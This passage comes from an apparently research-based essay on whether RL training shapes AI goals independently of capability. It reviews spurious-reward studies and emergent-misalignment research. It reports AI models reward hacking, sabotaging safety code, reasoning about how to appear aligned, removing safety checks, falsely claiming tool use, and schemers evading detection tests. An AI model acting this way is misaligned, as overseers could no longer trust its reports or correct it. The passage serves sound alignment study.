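*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that all three may act alike in training and very differently afterwards. Which of them appears would then depend on factors other than the reward, such as which motive is simplest for a network to represent, which produces decisions fastest, and what the network learned before. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an argument that schemers are likely because so many long-term goals would lead to scheming. A commenter objected that counting goals shows nothing unless we also know which goals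 neural networks tend to learn.

Developers could look for reward-seekers by credibly offering an AI high reward for behaviour they clearly don't want. A reward-seeker would accept. A schemer that wanted to stay in use might refuse, as a well-behaved system would, so a refusal would not show that the AI was well-behaved.

The schemer is the most worrying case of the orthogonality thesis, a system that can score highly in training with almost any long-term goal. If such systems are possible, we can infer very little about their goals from the reward. But Mallen and Shlegeris's model doesn't establish that training produces them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also concedes that the model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives, which could matter more than anything else. Häggström, Müller and Cannon disagree about this effect.

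### Looking inside the network

Evidence from inside a network might help where behaviour is ambiguous. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent must push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. It had no explicit world model, and its training method did not explicitly require planning.

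Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Each of the smallest probes read the activity for one square and had 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle on its own. Probes given the board instead of the network's activity did far worse, so the network must already have computed much of the answer.

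The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced promising routes that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent by altering the activity that represented its plan, so the plans were a cause of its behaviour.

This makes the distinction between Turner's model-free agents and planners that maximise reward less clear, since a model-free method produced a network that plans. But the network's plans end at the targets on the board. Covering the targets also completes the puzzle in every Sokoban level, so the probes can't show what the agent would do if the two required different moves. They are good evidence that the agent works out how to reach an end, but weaker evidence about why it pursues that end.

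Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared measures of behaviour and internal representations in the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a grid drawn in text and told it to move to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly change its performance, as one would expect if it was pursuing the goal and not following some quirk of the layout.

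However, the model sometimes picked up keys it had no use for. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them held a key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model indifferent to keys would presumably do so in about half. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key. Perhaps the model had learned from its training text that keys are usually worth having. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which were not trained on text, overvalued keys because keys had led to reward.

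Arghal and colleagues then used probes to recover the model's internal map of the grid. The map was coarse but kept the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Such a map can help distinguish between two explanations for a wrong move that behaviour alone can't separate. The model may still be pursuing the goal but have an inaccurate map, or it may have an accurate map and be pursuing something else.

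*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It criticises both the behavioural approach and the search for goals inside networks, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, there may be no fact about what the CoinRun agent wanted. Researchers could still ask which description of its goal best predicts what it does next, and the reward function would be a poor answer.

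### When the goal is an input

Goal-conditioned policies seem to avoid these problems because the user states the goal and the agent acts on it. But it is not obvious that such an agent has a final goal.

On one view, a policy that takes its target as an input is a tool, like a satellite navigation system. The system can plan a route to any address, but people don't think it wants to get there. The final goal belongs to the person who types in the destination. On another view, the network and its current target together form an agent whose goal is whatever the user has supplied. A third possibility is that the agent has one permanent goal, to do what its current input specifies, and treats each target as a means to that.

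Adding a button to the corridor could separate these views, which ordinary tests don't do. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 with cell 5 as its target, and every step that ends in the target earns 1. Pressing the button takes one step and moves the target to the agent's own cell. An agent that wants to match its current target should press at once, for a return of 10 instead of the 9 it would get by walking. An agent that wants to reach cell 5 for its own sake should leave the button alone and try to stop anyone else from pressing it. A tool would neither press the button nor stop others from pressing it. It would head for cell 5, and if someone else pressed the button, it would stop where it was.

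In the usual training set-up, the target stays fixed during each attempt and the agent cannot change it, so training gives the agent no reason to develop any attitude towards its future targets. The tool view is the simplest description of such agents, but it could be wrong for a system trained in an environment where it could influence its own instructions.

Supplied goals may not be the only influences on behaviour. Tirinzoni and colleagues' humanoid, for example, also favoured human-like movement. Other systems generate their own targets and pass them to a goal-conditioned policy. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such agents, with an additional component that can reject bad targets. If such a system has a final goal, researchers should look for it in the components that propose and approve the targets, not in the policy that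 reaches them.

The choice of view affects what goal-conditioned agents can show about orthogonality. If the goal is whatever the user supplies, a single network is a direct example of the same skills serving many goals, though unevenly, as the nine hand positions showed. If the network is a tool, the experiments show that many possible users could use its skills, much like those of Armstrong's Oracle. Bostrom's thesis is about agents with final goals, so a tool would support it only once someone had attached it to a system that supplied its own goals.

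Language models make the question harder, because users can give them almost any goal in words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposes thinking of a language model as an author or actor that can simulate many characters, including the assistant. In that view, any final goals might belong to the character rather than to the network that plays it.

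## Language models trained with random or wrong rewards

Language models also get their skill from a different source than agents trained from scratch. A network that starts with random weights does nothing useful until it has been trained with rewards. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human text, so it may already be able to do most of what is rewarded before it receives any reward. Some language models improve at mathematics almost as much when the rewards are random or wrong as when they are correct. This appears to support premise 1, since one method reaches similar skill under opposed rewards.

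### Adding reward to a pretrained model

The experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes as a main method for improving language models' reasoning. The model receives a question, such as a maths problem, and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program then compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The language model is the policy, each token is an action, and the reward comes only after the last token.

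A network trained from scratch would have almost nothing to learn from with this reward, because it would produce gibberish, which practically never earns anything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that Alibaba specialised for mathematics, already solves 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, before it is trained on any reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, find that this kind of training succeeds only if the starting model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour.

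### Gains from coin tosses and wrong answers

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and kept everything else the same. A spurious reward carries little or no information about whether an answer is right, or favours wrong answers.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
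| Majority vote | The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Wrong labels | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 | 63.2% |

To make the wrong labels, Shao and colleagues found the model's most common answer to each training question and kept only the questions where that answer was wrong. They then rewarded the model for repeating the wrong answer. The random reward did not depend on the response. The model eventually gained 15 to 20 points whether the chance of a reward was 70% or 0.1%, but it learned nothing when there were no rewards.

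Other models mostly did not benefit from spurious rewards. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models generally stayed level or got worse, and OLMo 2 models improved markedly only with correct rewards. The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On the 2025 edition, whose questions date from after the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

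### How random rewards can change a model

These experiments use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to each question, here 16, and the training program converts each response's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The program then makes the tokens in the right responses more likely and those in the wrong responses less likely. If all 16 responses get the same reward, the program leaves these probabilities unchanged.

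When a coin toss decides the reward, every response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates from it average to zero. It doesn't help if most of the rewarded responses are correct, because most of the penalised ones will be correct too.

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a safeguard GRPO takes from PPO, supplies the missing direction. Their program makes eight updates from each batch of responses, and clipping limits how far those updates can move the policy. R is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. A positive advantage has no further effect once R exceeds 1.2, nor does a negative one once R falls below 0.8.

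With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average while R is between 0.8 and 1.2. Only the downward pushes remain when R is above 1.2, and only the upward ones remain when it is below 0.8. Clipping therefore pulls each token's probability back towards its old value, but it affects common and rare tokens differently.

| Old probability of the token | Clipping pushes it up below | Clipping pushes it down above |
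|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02, which is impossible |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

Training can raise a common token's probability to 1 without hitting a limit, but it hits one almost immediately when raising a rare token's probability. Over many updates, the model should therefore do more of what it already tended to do.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is reasoning in code. In 65% of its answers, the model writes Python and then predicts the output, because it can't run the program. It is right 60.9% of the time when it does this and 28.0% when it doesn't. After training with spurious rewards, it reasoned in code in over 90% of its answers. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same words lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points, because that model does worse when it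 uses code.

But more frequent code can't be the whole explanation. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in 95% of its answers, and its answers with and without code stayed as accurate as before, its score would rise by only about 10 points. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong labels still produced their full gain on MATH-500. The researchers suggest that training also encouraged other useful habits in the model, such as less repetition.

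*Spurious Rewards* tested whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards by removing it in three ways. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though some runs still did well by chance. The 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, while the 2026 ICML version presents clipping as the explanation. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found that the learning algorithm matters. Under random rewards, the model's performance stayed flat with simpler algorithms, whereas GRPO and PPO could raise or lower it considerably. In a toy problem with no language model, GRPO drifted towards choices that were already likely, but the basic policy-gradient method did not.

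### Memorised answers and low starting scores

A different explanation is benchmark contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a more recent set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

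Wu and colleagues then combined random numbers and operations to generate arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards had merely helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

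This conclusion is compatible with the clipping explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that if the model has memorised an answer, the tokens of that answer are already likely, and clipping favours likely tokens. Clipping would then strengthen the model's habit of recalling answers it had memorised from contaminated data.

The new arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty, which weakens the comparison. They require long calculations with answers to many decimal places, and Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for near misses. A habit that helps with algebra problems might not help with these calculations, even if no test questions had leaked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly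 before training and correctly afterwards, and the model could have improved for other reasons.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the size of the gains. They compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardised scores for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were far too low, and some trained models did worse than the original models did when tested properly. Better prompts and settings could have produced similar scores without training.

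There is good evidence that Qwen's starting score depends heavily on the prompt. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised it by 19.4 points on MATH-500, nearly as much as random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning, and that the training largely restored it to its level without the template. On this account, the training mostly taught the model to handle the test's format. But a low starting score doesn't explain how random rewards could teach even that, so a full explanation must also cover how those rewards updated the model.

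### The case against clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got nearly the opposite result from Shao and colleagues. The model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping applied to no more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that, for typical settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping can't supply a useful signal.

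The calculation is less decisive than the experiments because it compares only the sizes of the two parts. Under random rewards, the larger part points in a new direction at every update and partly cancels out, while a smaller part with a constant direction accumulates. If the ratio were exactly 17 and the smaller part never changed direction, the two totals would be equal in size after about 17², or 289, updates, which is fewer than Shao and colleagues' runs included.

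Chen and colleagues found that clipping makes the model more confident by concentrating probability on fewer responses. This helps only if those responses are correct. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder questions, its score fluctuated without improving much.

They propose that stronger models gain more because random rewards do them less harm. Suppose c of the G responses in a group are right. With correct rewards, the right responses' scores exceed the group average by a total of c(G − c)/G. With random rewards, the expected total is zero, so the expected loss is c(G − c)/G. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if 8 responses are right and 1.75 if 14 are.

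The formula measures what the model fails to learn, which is little when it already gets most answers right. This explains why random rewards might not harm a strong model, but not why they would improve it. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model that is right 2 times in 16 has the same expected loss as one that is right 14 times. Chen and colleagues partly address this by showing that, for models that are right more than half the time, the share of the loss from groups where mistaken rewards outnumber missed ones falls as accuracy rises.

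Chen and colleagues' evidence from other models is stronger. A version of Llama 3.1-8B trained on a better model's reasoning improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards, before training became unstable and its score collapsed. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, though it may have seen the same leaked questions as the larger version. So leaked questions don't seem to be enough to produce the gains. It is less clear whether they are necessary, because Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and the better model had also been contaminated with MATH-500.

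*Mirage or Method?* reaches a similar conclusion using a wider range of models and tasks. It finds that these counterintuitive results depend mainly on how good the model already is at the task, measured by whether it succeeds at least once in several attempts.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic word problems to avoid leaked test questions. They took saved copies of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its original training and gave each 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

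Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised the model's score by more than about half a percentage point. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised that by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by 4.3. The developers then trained the model further on selected high-quality and task-focused text, a stage called mid-training. Shortly after this stage began, the model solved 13.5% of the problems, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%.

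In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it learned from. They took the copies from just before and just after the start of mid-training and trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. With responses from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier copy gained 0.6. With responses from the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 and the earlier copy gained 2.9. In each case, both copies saw the same number of correct answers that happened to be rewarded, so Chen and colleagues' account can't explain why the later copy gained more.

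Random rewards can improve a model's maths scores even when it trains without real questions. Mao and colleagues replaced the text of each training problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs with random rewards rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real test problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. It seems that the instruction prompted the model to behave as it does when solving problems, and that some sequences of random updates strengthened this behaviour.

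The best run is a generous measure, because picking it requires knowing the right answers. Across twelve copies of the model saved during mid-training, random rewards changed the average score by between −11.8 and 26.8 points, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. This variation may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit for the finished OLMo 2 model.

These results rule out leaked test questions as the only cause of such gains, but they don't show how much leakage contributed to Qwen's scores on MATH-500. In an October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi list clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations. They consider the question open because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. But all three explanations attribute the improvement to what the model had learned before it received any reward.

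### What the rewards taught

Shao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B don't directly test premise 1, which is about how well an agent does under its own reward. The results look like goal-agnostic competence because the model ends up fairly good at mathematics whichever reward it receives, but MATH-500 measures correct answers.

In Sowerby and colleagues' grid, each state kept its random value, but when a language model is trained with random rewards, the program draws a new one for every response. Every possible policy therefore earns the same average reward, so the reward sets no goal, not even an arbitrary one, and the normalised score is undefined.

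The wrong labels do favour some responses over others, but the model trained on them still answered 73.5% of the test problems correctly. A model aiming for wrong answers could have written arbitrary numbers. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the truth, so the reward reinforced mostly sound reasoning, and that the model had to state a readable answer to earn any reward. The training reward therefore describes the model's later behaviour badly, as it did for the CoinRun agents, and the experiment doesn't show a model using mathematical skill to get answers wrong.

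Consistently reversing the reward has a different effect. When Wu and colleagues rewarded wrong answers to their arithmetic problems instead of right ones, Qwen's accuracy quickly collapsed. However, this is another reversal that makes the task trivial, because wrong answers are easy to produce.

Rewards can also redirect a pretrained model towards something pointless. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for including the word "python", it did so in over 99% of its answers within 20 steps. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker for some arithmetic tasks accepted right answers but also wrong ones that contained the same word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a faultless checker. Here the reward had a pattern that the model could find, and the model stopped giving right answers once it no longer needed them.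 (Some rewards for bad behaviour change a model's aims much more broadly.)

If pretraining supplied most of the mathematical skill, we should expect similar test scores under correct and random rewards whether or not that skill could serve other goals. In that case, similar scores should barely change anyone's confidence in premise 1.

These results don't show that reward can only bring out existing skills. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, contrasts these small experiments with much larger-scale training, which he expects to teach new behaviour. He quotes the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who points out that DeepMind's Go and chess agents gained knowledge beyond the human level from reward alone. AlphaZero started without pretrained skills, so a random reward would have had none to bring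 out.

Shao and colleagues' runs took about a day on eight processors, a tiny addition to the training that had already produced the model. Changing the reward in that last stage does not change what the model learned earlier. Testing whether a language model's skill depends on its training objective would also require varying the pretraining, but all five Qwen models they compared began from the same pretrained network.

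## Language models rewarded for bad behaviour

A random reward gives a language model no goal to pursue, and a reward for wrong answers can make its task trivial. A pretrained model that kept its skills while its goal changed would be better evidence for the orthogonality thesis. OpenAI researchers first came close to producing such a model by accident.

### A reversed sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People picked the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The language model then trained on the reward

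R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, and π and ρ are the probabilities that the current model and the original model give it. The second term penalises drift towards text that the original model would rarely write, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

During one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The instructions had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

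Reversing the sign of the whole reward R would normally produce incoherent text, because the penalty for unnatural writing becomes a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, which cancelled the first reversal for that term. Training therefore favoured the worst-rated text that still read like natural language.

Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best policy under the penalty, in which the probability of each continuation is proportional to ρ × e^(r/β). The table applies this formula to four invented continuations, with β = 0.5.

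| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | Probability after training | Probability with r reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant sentence | About 50% | 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Unpleasant sentence | About 50% | −1 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Cheerful gibberish | One in a million | 3 | 0.01% | Almost 0 |
| Hostile gibberish | One in a million | −3 | Almost 0 | 0.01% |

Without the penalty, the best policy would always write one of the two kinds of gibberish. Consistent with this, when the researchers removed the penalty from a related task with the normal sign, the model produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly".

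In this formula, fluency comes from the original model and direction from the reward, so reversing the reward does not make the text less fluent. This resembles the planner with a replaceable reward function. However, the penalty makes some goals harder to reach than others. To become as common as a sentence that the original model writes half the time, gibberish would need a score about 6.6 points higher.

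The accident is an example of a model trained towards the opposite of its intended goal, but it is weak evidence about skill because the continuations were only 24 tokens long and nobody tested what else the reversed model could do.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a much more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In these roughly 6,000 examples, an assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security flaws, without mentioning the flaws.

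The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Two comparison models also gave almost none. One had trained on secure code, and the other on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The second comparison suggests that the apparent motive behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

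This fine-tuning taught the model to imitate examples, so it involved no reward. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on requests about code, health, law and car maintenance. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers, and another rewarded accurate ones for comparison.

The models rewarded for inaccuracy became increasingly misaligned during training, and Wang and colleagues found significant misalignment in many of the domains. The misalignment was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Such effects can spread far beyond the subject of the training data. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice about cars, and when asked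 for quick ways to make money, it gave suggestions that included robbing a bank.

A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

Developers are unlikely to reward bad advice on purpose, but they may reward other bad behaviour by mistake. This can happen through reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated, for instance by passing a programming test without solving the problem. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about possible exploits and then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used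 for its real models.

Once the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of misalignment rose. When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. About half of its answers to simple questions about its goals involved reasoning about how to appear aligned. Other models, whose training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, cheated just as readily but did not become broadly misaligned.

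In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this pattern with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They combined ten measures of misconduct into a score from 0 to 1. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time, and their five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained on tasks without the flaws showed no such rise. Models told that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. However, they note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from that instruction.

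Bad behaviour doesn't always spread so widely. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, the same as a version trained with a stricter grader. But it was more likely to claim to have used tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

### How far the rates can be trusted

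Several works reproduce the basic effect. One of them, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reports it in three families of models, some with only half a billion parameters. It also extends the effect from code to advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026).

The rates depend a good deal on how researchers measure them, and they usually have another language model grade the answers. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regraded one set of answers in several reasonable ways, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular but harmless opinions about art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Some apparent changes of aims may therefore come from training on any unusual material, which can weaken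 a model's earlier safety training.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds another reason for caution. A misaligned model seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but much of this recovery depended on the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the quick recovery largely disappeared.

These problems make it unwise to compare rates from different studies. They matter less for comparisons within a study, where the same grader scores models that differ only in their training. For instance, harmless but odd data can't explain why Betley and colleagues' two sets of flawed code had such different effects.

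### Whether the skills survived

These experiments can be read as supporting orthogonality. Brief extra training gave capable models worse aims but seems to have left most of their capability intact. A model can apparently use the same knowledge of medicine or programming to help a user or to harm one.

Some direct evidence suggests that capability survives. According to Gupta and colleagues, Betley's team found that scores on certain standard benchmarks dropped little, although few studies have tested a broader range of abilities. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced misaligned models whose answers were coherent 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work. But coherence is weak evidence of capability, because a model could write clear sentences and still have become worse at mathematics.

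Researchers' choice of which models to report can also make capability look more robust than it is. In OpenAI's reinforcement learning experiments, later versions of the models were more misaligned but less coherent, so Wang and colleagues reported the latest version of each model that was incoherent less than 5% of the time. This is a sensible way to study misalignment separately from gibberish, but it means the results can't show how much coherence a model would keep if it were trained further towards the new aim.

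Giving wrong answers doesn't necessarily take skill either. All but one of Wang and colleagues' models that were rewarded for inaccuracy eventually earned nearly the maximum reward, but a model doesn't have to know much medicine to give bad medical advice. The sabotage in Anthropic's study is better evidence of competence, because the model had to understand the code well enough to undermine it while appearing to help.

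Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. So few examples could hardly have restored a large amount of lost knowledge, so if the recovered model was as capable as the original, most of its knowledge must have survived the change in goals. Testing the model's abilities before, during and after misalignment would provide stronger evidence than this inference.

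Even if the model kept all its skills, it isn't clear that it acquired a new final goal. A model that gives misaligned answers 20% of the time and normal answers otherwise seems to have a mixture of tendencies rather than to be steadily pursuing one bad goal.

### Why the aims move together

The second reading concerns which aims changed. Training rewarded o3-mini for being wrong about a few subjects, and the model also began to behave badly in other ways, though nobody had rewarded it for hostility to people in general. If goals were as easy to combine as the numbers in the corridor planner's reward list, we would expect a model rewarded for bad advice about cars to behave well otherwise.

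Wang and colleagues attribute the spread of bad behaviour to the characters a model learns about in pretraining. Human text depicts many people who give bad advice, and these people tend to have other faults too. OpenAI suggests asking, "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on".

As an invented example, suppose that human text contains 19 generally malicious advisers for every adviser who is malicious only about cars. Both types give bad advice about cars equally often, so more examples of such advice leave the odds at 19 to 1 in favour of general malice. Training then adds good advice about health, which the car-only adviser would always give but the generally malicious adviser would give only one time in ten. After two such examples, the odds of general malice fall to 0.19 to 1, or a probability of about 16%.

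Wang and colleagues found evidence of such characters inside the models. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features. The feature with the most control over misalignment responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Several of the other influential features concerned sarcasm. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to having a "bad boy persona".

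Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features weaken in misaligned models, and that restoring certain ones improves the models' behaviour. So training may weaken the helpful character as well as strengthen a bad one.

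Jose and Stastny tested the role of text most directly by training some models, before reinforcement learning, on invented documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views. The models that later learned to cheat also adopted those views, which suggests that associations in training text can determine which traits appear together.

Breaking an association was harder. Models trained on other documents, which presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, came to describe it favourably. But after learning to cheat, these models were more misaligned than the others, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Their new stated belief did not determine what they learned from cheating.

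### How tight the bundles are

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against explaining the effect as a switch to an evil character. They measured how close 822 test questions were to the training examples in the original model's internal representations. After training, questions close to the examples drew much worse answers than distant ones, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct. They found no such pattern when they instead instructed a model to play an evil character.

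Part of this correlation may simply reflect how open-ended the questions were. In three of the four training sets, the closest questions also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for bad answers. This was not true of the fourth set, insecure code, where distance still predicted misconduct.

The form of the training data mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also calculated the direction in which each kind of training moved a model's internal activity. In the table, 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

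| Model | Two kinds of training | Similarity of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

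Training on harmless opinions about art moved Qwen in almost the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice, provided that both took the form of conversation. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned. These results are evidence against a single evil character, which ought to produce similar directions across different kinds of harmful training data.

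The persona explanation can accommodate some of this if models have learned many bad characters. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on flawed code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful suggestions. But the more characters the explanation allows, the less it predicts about any one case. The evidence supports a looser claim, that training on one bad behaviour makes related ones more likely, and that which behaviours are related depends on both human text and the form of the examples.

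Some combinations seem easier to reach than others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 training schedules on one model and one kind of data. None reduced the model's broader misbehaviour without fitting the narrow training data less well. Li and colleagues also describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

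But models can also learn to misbehave in only one narrow way. Models trained under instructions that present cheating as acceptable can learn to cheat without the other misconduct. Wang and colleagues also repaired one copy of their misaligned GPT-4o with good health advice instead of secure code. Its general misalignment fell to 0.5%, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than the copy repaired with secure code. The copy repaired with health advice is close to the example of the adviser who is bad about only one subject.

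The bundles therefore count against the training reading of the orthogonality thesis, but not the possibility reading. They also link goals to other goals, whereas the thesis is about links between goals and intelligence. Even if cheats were usually also liars, there could still be cheats and honest people at every level of ability.

Goals and intelligence are still indirectly linked in language models, because the human text that gives models most of their skill also teaches them which traits go together. Developers who rely on this text also inherit those associations, and may benefit from them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues study whether rewarding good conduct in some realistic situations makes a model behave better in others, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*.

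### Whether capable models come to share values

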